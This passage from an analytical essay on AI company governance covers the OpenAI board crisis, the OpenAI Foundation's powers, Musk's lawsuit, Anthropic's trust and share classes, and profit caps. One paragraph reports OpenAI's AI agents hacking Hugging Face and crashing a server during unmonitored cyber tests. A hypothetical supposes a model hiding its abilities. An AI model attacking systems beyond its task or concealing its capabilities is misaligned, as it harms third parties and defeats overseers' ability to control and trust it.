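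Microsoft heard the news only moments before it became public. It declared support for OpenAI's new leaders but privately pressed the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

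On November 19 the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed it too. On November 22 the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

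#### What the directors didn't control

The directors had and kept the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they depended on other people for almost everything that made control of OpenAI valuable.

OpenAI could not fund its research from its own income, so it needed more money from Microsoft and the other investors, who had just watched the board risk their whole investment. Microsoft also owned the data centres OpenAI used, having been its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could therefore have carried on with much the same work.

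The employees could leave at any time, and if all 700 had gone, the board would have been in charge of about 70 people. Many employees also owned shares that would have become nearly worthless. The directors gave them little reason to take the board's side, since the statement accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Better communication might have kept some of the staff, though probably not enough to run the company.

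The director who was willing to see the company destroyed had a good legal point, because a nonprofit devoted to safe AI may have excellent reasons to close a business that builds dangerous AI. But closing OpenAI would have protected the public only if the work had stopped, and the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, an ordinary company in which the nonprofit had no say.

AGI could make a board like this stronger. If AI could do most of the research, a mass resignation would do the company less harm, and legal ownership of the models would be worth more. The directors would still need the owner of the data centres to keep the servers running and managers to carry out their orders.

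### Ice cream and the risk of doing too much

The usual worry about mission entities is that they will do too little, because they need investors' money and employees' goodwill. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, and compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a Ben & Jerry's board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street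 can veto*, reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the following months. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that the directors harmed investors and also set back their own cause. They think the same thing happened at OpenAI. Altman stayed, while most of the directors who had worried about him left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief who had briefly replaced Altman, each later founded a competing company.

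The danger to investors was real, but OpenAI had warned them about it. Fried and Reiter accept that if a mission entity hurts investors while advancing its mission, it may be working as intended. Their case therefore depends on whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, which is much harder to show. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and a board that had kept quiet might have achieved nothing. Two companies are also a small sample, and deciding whether to sell ice cream in Israel is very different from deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

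Some companies have prospered for decades under the control of a charitable trust or foundation. A trust that supports a school appoints every director of the Hershey chocolate company, and a foundation appoints most of the board of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But the school needs Hershey's profits, and the foundation pays for medical research largely out of Novo Nordisk's. The trust and the foundation therefore want roughly what the other shareholders want. OpenAI's nonprofit has to be willing to give up profits, so Hershey's long success is poor evidence that OpenAI's arrangement will work.

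Fried and Reiter also point out that a mission entity at one company does little for the public if the company's competitors don't have one, because those competitors will rush to take whatever profitable opportunities the company turns down.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a large stake. Fried and Reiter think one reason for the proposal was that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

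OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. These elected officials supervise charities on the public's behalf. After talking to both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the two states accepted the revised plan.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Its 26% stake, compared with Microsoft's 27%, was worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also received a warrant that could bring it more shares. The Foundation controls the company through "Class N" shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors regardless of the size of its stake. (Anthropic uses the same name for shares that carry almost no votes.) Holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes can remove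 up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains OpenAI's promises to the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the nearly identical conditions that Delaware set in a Statement of No Objection.

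| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' money or any other interest | OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation's board can require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | It relies on the company for information |
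| Overlapping directors | The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Notice to the states | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own powers | The states get time to object but no automatic veto |

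The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law normally requires. If OpenAI had built the model in the earlier virus example, its directors could not treat the higher share price as a reason to release it. But a mission to benefit all of humanity is broad enough to support almost any sincere decision. The directors could still argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful company got ahead, or that OpenAI needed the revenue to build safe AGI.

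The agreements also partly fill a gap in PBC law, under which nobody can sue on humanity's behalf to make directors consider its interests. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office takes OpenAI's to be "all of humanity". A San Francisco court can settle disputes about the agreement with California. But an attorney general may also want to protect the state's economy. California's memorandum begins with praise for OpenAI's jobs and its billion-dollar contribution to the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. An attorney general who halted a profitable release might drive away a large employer to protect people who mostly live elsewhere.

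The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to surrender the Class N shares. Surrendering them would be a change of control, so California would presumably get its 21 days' notice and might then go to court.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the Foundation's directors are about as free to override investors as their predecessors were in 2023, but doubt that they will do so soon. Rivals have caught up, so slowing OpenAI down would achieve less, and its best engineers could still take an abandoned project elsewhere. The board's membership has also changed. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, though D'Angelo, who kept his seat throughout, had helped to dismiss him.

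### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He claimed that, with Microsoft's help, they had broken a charitable trust funded partly by his donations and had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce.

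On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the suit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

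Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, as the Daily Journal explains. A three-year limit makes it hard to challenge a nonprofit that turns into a business in stages. A donor who sues at the first stage has little harm to show because the nonprofit still controls everything, but waiting for the last stage may mean missing the deadline.

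The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, or whether Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, as OpenAI argued. The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". He may be right about Musk's motives, but the damages would have gone to the nonprofit, and Musk could have had a good case even if his motives were selfish.

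Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when. The attorneys general can still act after the verdict. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on the facts OpenAI had supplied, but kept all his other rights.

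### How the Foundation has used its powers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the states approved the restructuring, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That was unfair to the directors who dismissed Altman, and testimony at Musk's trial has since weakened the point further. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back.

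Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, welcomes this testimony but doubts that the committee can oversee OpenAI properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them monitor the company. Under the agreements, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The directors could therefore ask for a team of inspectors at any time. But they may never do so if the others agree with Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

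The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 makes this look like a serious weakness. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. It had not been monitoring the models' reasoning as usual during the tests involved. After the attack, the company took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

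These were decisions about safety, in which the directors are allowed to consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore classes OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with that rule. The evidence of carelessness is clearer than the evidence that anyone put profit first. Outsiders do not know whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, its power to halt a release was of little use, because these models caused the damage before OpenAI had released them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

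The two boards also still overlap almost completely. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards in July. Not For Private Gain objects that both banks are significant OpenAI customers. A director can hardly act as an independent check on a decision he made on the other board, even with the yearly training that the agreements require on keeping the two roles separate.

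A more promising appointment came in September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Choosing him suggests that the board wanted more than reassurance. If he stays off the company's board, he also gives the Foundation the second separate director that Delaware required by late October. California's wording, however, specifies a "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already on the board in 2025.

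The OpenAI Files, an online archive published in 2025 by the watchdog groups the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collects similar complaints about OpenAI's governance and Altman's leadership. OpenAI rejects the charge that it has abandoned its purpose. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of its critics' legal arguments fail when the facts are described fairly. It can also point out that donations could never have paid for its research, and that a nonprofit that didn't control a leading AI company would have little influence over how anyone builds AGI.

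The restructuring has also made the nonprofit very rich. The New York Times valued the Foundation at $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and most of that is OpenAI stock. If halting a release cut the share price by a tenth, the Foundation could lose about $17 billion it might have spent on curing diseases. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more for humanity than another month of testing. This wealth makes the Foundation more like the trust that owns Hershey. It makes a repeat of 2023 less likely, but it also makes the Foundation less likely to stop OpenAI from taking profitable risks.

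### The planned stock-market listing

In August 2026, two months after OpenAI's confidential filing, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November, according to Kitson, Brockman spoke only of being ready in 2027.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive the listing. Both should survive unless the Foundation agrees to change them, and the states would get notice of any cut in the shares' rights. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

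But investors can refuse to buy, or offer a low price, if they dislike a board that may ignore their interests. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. SoftBank's condition helped bring about the last restructuring, and buyers of listed shares could create similar pressure for another.

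## A trust that elects most of the board: Anthropic

Anthropic lets trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could lose part of its own wealth by halting a release. Anthropic's trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a single share in the company. The share has no claim on profits, but it elects four of the seven directors, with a condition on one of the four.

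The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and get no shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If a delay to a new model cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the trustees would lose no money.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Trustees usually look after property for someone else, such as a child who has inherited a house, and that person can sue them for neglecting it. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a purpose instead of particular people. Morley and colleagues, who helped design Anthropic's trust as its outside lawyers, explain that its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines profit with responsible AI development and with the interests of the people it affects.

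Anthropic's directors already have to balance those interests because the company is a PBC. But in 2023 Anthropic argued that this duty was not enough, because only shareholders can hold directors to account and companies often pay directors in shares. The trust would add a shareholder with different aims. Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business, but it might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

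The trust gained its power in stages. Anthropic's investment documents from 2021 provided for a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. The company turned this committee into the trust, which could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, and had to be able to elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner.

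The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter before the listing, lists examples such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these decisions, so if they object, they have to persuade or replace the directors. The trustees can also ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

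### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Shareholders can't vote a trustee out, but the other trustees can decline to reappoint one.

The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

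Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports his view. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but none of the current four made their name in AI safety. Since their main job is to choose directors, experience running large institutions is useful. But they also need to recognise when a company's reassuring safety report is wrong, and a specialist would be much better at that.

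The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. He left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a good reason not to annoy its executives, even without owning any shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was too friendly to the company as a trustee. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would remove much of this incentive.

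### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public at $83 each, not counting extra shares that the banks could buy. At the same time, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. The $117 billion includes $12.5 billion from Google and AMD that replaced financing they had already promised.

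Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
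| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors, with limits on one seat |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1%, so they control the election of the three directors whom shareholders choose. The trust elects three others by itself. It also nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to this director's appointment and removal. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the committee refuses, it can put the decision to a vote of the company's employees. The trust can remove this director without approval if it alleges misconduct.

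In describing the earlier charter, loops says the trust elects all four of its directors, and does not mention any such condition. So the founders appear to have gained both this check on the trust and their majority of the general vote as the company prepared to go public.

The trust's own power helped make the check possible. The stock exchange normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can do that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

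### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose all seven seats on Anthropic's board are full, and the company's safety staff suspect that a new internal model is hiding some of its abilities. The trustees want the company to stop using the model, but the founders want to keep using it because a rival is close behind.

The trustees can't order the company to stop. They can only ask the directors to act. Popular AI notes that Anthropic, in its filing, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the three directors elected by the trust alone vote to stop and the three elected by shareholders vote to continue, the seventh director decides.

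If one of its own three directors sides with the founders, the trust can replace that director. This may take time, and the replacement must still decide independently, but the trustees can eventually find three people who agree with them. They cannot be sure of a fourth, because if the seventh director supports the founders, the trust needs the committee's consent to replace that director, and Daniela Amodei and her colleagues are unlikely to give it. The employees might then have to decide.

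The founders can't be sure of four votes either, because only the trust can nominate someone for the seventh seat. But leaving the seat empty could help them. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie on the board as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company kept that rule, he could break a 3–3 tie in the founders' favor while the seat was empty.

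The employees' vote gives staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could support either their chief executive or the trust without having to resign or threaten to. Their shares would give them a reason to prefer the profitable choice, but many of them might know more about the model than the trustees, and would not want to work beside something dangerous.

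Giving the founders a check on the trust could benefit the public in some cases. The trustees choose their own successors, so a few poor choices could leave the trust in the hands of people who care little about safety. The founders could then stop the trust from filling the seventh seat with someone reckless. But in the more worrying case, where the founders are under pressure from competitors and the trustees want them to slow down, the check weakens the trust.

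### If outside investors disagree with both

Suppose the trust and the founders agree to withhold a profitable model for a year, but every outside investor wants to sell it immediately. The investors propose new candidates for the three board seats that shareholders fill.

The investors' candidates would lose even if every other Class A shareholder voted for them, because the founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, so outsiders have less than the remaining 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. The trust would keep its own directors, and the investors might have nobody on the board who agreed with them.

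The investors would have a chance only if the founders disagreed with each other. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Suppose three founders support the existing directors, three support the investors' candidates, and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes went to the investors' candidates, 60% of the special share's votes would too, and those candidates would win. But the investors would gain only three of the seven seats, and the trust would still choose or nominate the other four.

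Shareholders could also sell their shares, sue over the balance between profit and the public interest, or refuse to buy new shares. Anthropic could withstand a refusal to buy shares for a while, because the $117 billion it had raised exceeded the about $70.7 billion of commitments that fell due in the 12 months after September. Over a longer period it would need much more money, so the founders would have to persuade investors to pay for new data centres even if they could comfortably outvote them.

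#### After the founders leave

The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Anthropic would then divide its directors into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms. KSL points out that companies once commonly used such terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

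The trust's share does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust would certainly be more powerful than it is now, since nobody else would hold a guaranteed majority of the general vote. The trustees' choice of successors therefore matters even if they never win an argument with the current founders.

### Who can change or end the trust

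Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, there were three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

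If those terms still apply, an agreement with the directors alone has not been enough since February. The main threat to the trustees is the shareholders' power to override them. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" and explained that an experimental body might turn out badly. The majority required for an override was supposed to rise as the trust gained power.

Reports before the listing put that majority at 85%, but the figure remains unconfirmed for the listed company. The charter that Anthropic amended in September doesn't let shareholders override the trust, according to loops. It lets the trust's special share become an ordinary one only if the trust consents and a large majority of several other share classes agree. Any override must therefore be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in early October. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor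 dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, also argued that even the exact percentage would mean little unless people knew who held the votes. If the override still requires 85% and the founders' special share counts towards it, outside investors could not end the trust without the founders. The founders could end it with about 70% of the Class A votes, because their 50.1% plus 70% of the remaining 49.9% is about 85%. If only the Class A shares count, the result could be quite different.

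Public shareholders might well agree to end a trust that was costing them money. An 85% threshold could therefore stop investors from abolishing the trust on their own, but not stop founders and investors from abolishing it together. Publishing the agreement would let everyone check this. The trust is supposed to protect the public, so the rules for abolishing it should be published unless there is a very good reason to keep them secret.

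Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires the special share. Directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on public benefit. But the legal duty to balance profit with the public interest is so easy to meet that it would be a poor substitute for trustees who could replace the directors.

### How much difference the trust makes

The main argument for the trust is its independence. A trustee can support an expensive delay without losing money, and can choose directors who would also support it. In Anthropic's announcement that he had joined, Bernanke said the results of AI would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". He is right, and it matters who has the power to choose directors before an emergency, because there may be no time to argue about it afterwards.

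Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. Their advice can make a difference when executives are undecided, and a trustee with no shares can give it without worrying about their own wealth. The trust also has influence through the directors it has elected. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed to go public. Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he comes from an industry that must test its products before selling them.

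Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. It cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers, and it may be unable to remove a majority of the board it disagrees with. He is right about removal because, as the invented dispute shows, the trust can freely dismiss only three directors. Its lack of control over everyday decisions matters more at an AI company than at most others, because a model can cause great damage during an ordinary test, long before the trustees have found a new director.

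The trust has also been slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board only in 2024. Narasimhan took one of the trust's four seats in April 2026. Kreps left in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. All four seats were therefore full for at most a few weeks between February, when the trust gained the right to elect a majority, and the filing. For most of that time, the trust's directors could at best tie with the other directors in a vote, and the chief executive could break the tie.

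Finding a good director for such a company may be difficult, since many qualified people work for its competitors or customers. But five months is a long time to leave the seat empty when AI safety is at stake. The charter could set a deadline for filling the seat or let the trust name a temporary director.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023, and the law professor Roberto Tallarita still discussed the company's governance in those terms with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Outsiders can't easily judge the experiment because the trustees' advice is mostly private. To them, a trust that had stopped a dangerous project would look much like one that had never objected to anything. Anthropic could publish how often the trustees disagreed with its leaders and what happened next, without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

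### The trust compared with OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of its company, so it could win a dispute with the company more easily than Anthropic's trustees could win one with Anthropic. But the trustees would be more willing to enter a dispute, because they have no shares to lose. Anthropic could give them more of the Foundation's power by letting the trust appoint and remove its fourth director without anyone's consent.

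The public has a better chance of getting a dispute over OpenAI into court than one over Anthropic, because it can go through the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trust to the company itself and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither would have much reason to sue trustees who did nothing about a dangerous but profitable model.

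| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's controlling nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The trust elects three and nominates a fourth, subject to approval; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can remove them | The trust can remove its own three, but needs approval to remove the fourth without alleging misconduct; shareholders can remove the other three | The Foundation; holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes can also remove up to a third in 12 months, but the Foundation picks the replacements |
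| Who holds the money | Ordinary shareholders and business partners; the trust has no financial stake | Investors, employees and the Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock |
| Who can sue | The company and certain long-term shareholders can enforce the trust; shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the company's balance of interests | The attorneys general can enforce the Foundation's duties and agreements; shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the company's balance of interests |

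## Profit caps and contracts that change when AGI is declared

Trusts and foundations protect the public only if the people who run them use their powers. A contract can settle some questions in advance. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and offered Microsoft commercial rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, but it has since given up both limits.

### The 2019 profit cap

OpenAI (2019) set its profit cap at 100 times the original investment for its first round of investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit.

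OpenAI designed its profit cap so that investors would keep nearly all the profits if the company became a good software business, as they would at any start-up. If OpenAI built AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. The nonprofit would own the rest and use it to fund the mission.

Even a limit of 100 times the original investment can matter. An investor who bought in when a company was worth $3 billion would reach it, on paper, at $300 billion, ignoring any dilution from later share sales. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025.

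OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so its cap may have been different. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after 20, so the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its money.

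#### Who would want to gamble?

A cap also changes how much risk each side wants to take. Suppose the caps add up to $1 trillion, and OpenAI must choose between two plans. One is certain to pay out $1 trillion. The other has a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion and otherwise pays nothing, so both plans pay out $1 trillion on average.

Investors would strongly prefer the safe plan, which would give them $1 trillion. The gamble would give them only $100 billion on average, because the cap limits what they receive if it succeeds. The nonprofit would get nothing from the safe plan and an average of $900 billion from the gamble. Since the nonprofit controlled the company, directors who cared mainly about the nonprofit's wealth would have had a dangerous incentive to gamble. A cap therefore works best when the people in control aren't trying to maximise the nonprofit's income. The directors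 who dismissed Altman in 2023 evidently had other priorities.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The new structure met SoftBank's condition for new funding, and OpenAI said it would help the company raise capital and keep talented staff. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* says that unlimited returns also clear the way for a stock-market listing. Individually negotiated caps would have made a listing awkward, because two investors with the same stake could have had different claims on the profits.

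The nonprofit also got money it could use before OpenAI had paid its investors in full. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described this as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million, according to Slashdot. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, 凤凰网 reports.

In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns and cutting ties with them. In his story, which Willison quotes, the investors "had no legal recourse". OpenAI's actual investors didn't need legal recourse, because they could demand better terms years before that point, when OpenAI needed more of their money.

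### Comparing the cap with the new stake

Let *V* be all the money OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and *C* the sum of everyone's caps. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and then gets *V − C*. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V − C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C*/0.74.

If *C* is $1 trillion, an invented figure, the crossing point is about $1.35 trillion. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive, in trillions of dollars.

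| Total paid out (*V*) | Under the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.6 |

The stake is better for the nonprofit than the cap if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of the value of AGI, which is the case the cap was designed for.

Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely an AGI-sized payout is. Suppose OpenAI will pay out either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. On average, the cap is worth more to the nonprofit than its new shares if the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4%. At 10%, the nonprofit would have needed a 47% stake to break even. That is close to the stake of over half that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered fair, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete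 Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objects that the nonprofit previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits. "Theft" is too strong a word for a deal that two attorneys general reviewed, but a company that expects to build AGI can hardly argue that an AGI-sized payout is too unlikely to count.

The real value of *C* is not public. The earliest investors could together make at most about $100 billion in profit, and later investors and employees had their own caps. If *C* was only $200 billion, the crossing point was $270 billion, and the cap was an even better deal for the nonprofit.

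OpenAI's best reply is that *V* would have been smaller with the cap, because investors would have put in less money. This is plausible, but removing the cap would have to nearly triple the total payout for the nonprofit to do as well. With the cap, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion of a $3.6 trillion payout. Its new stake would be worth that much only if the payout rose to $10 trillion.

New share sales also shrink the Foundation's stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*. If OpenAI issued new shares for the full amount and the Foundation bought none, a 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%.

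#### How much does the warrant add?

The Foundation's warrant gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires, 15 years after the restructuring. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives.

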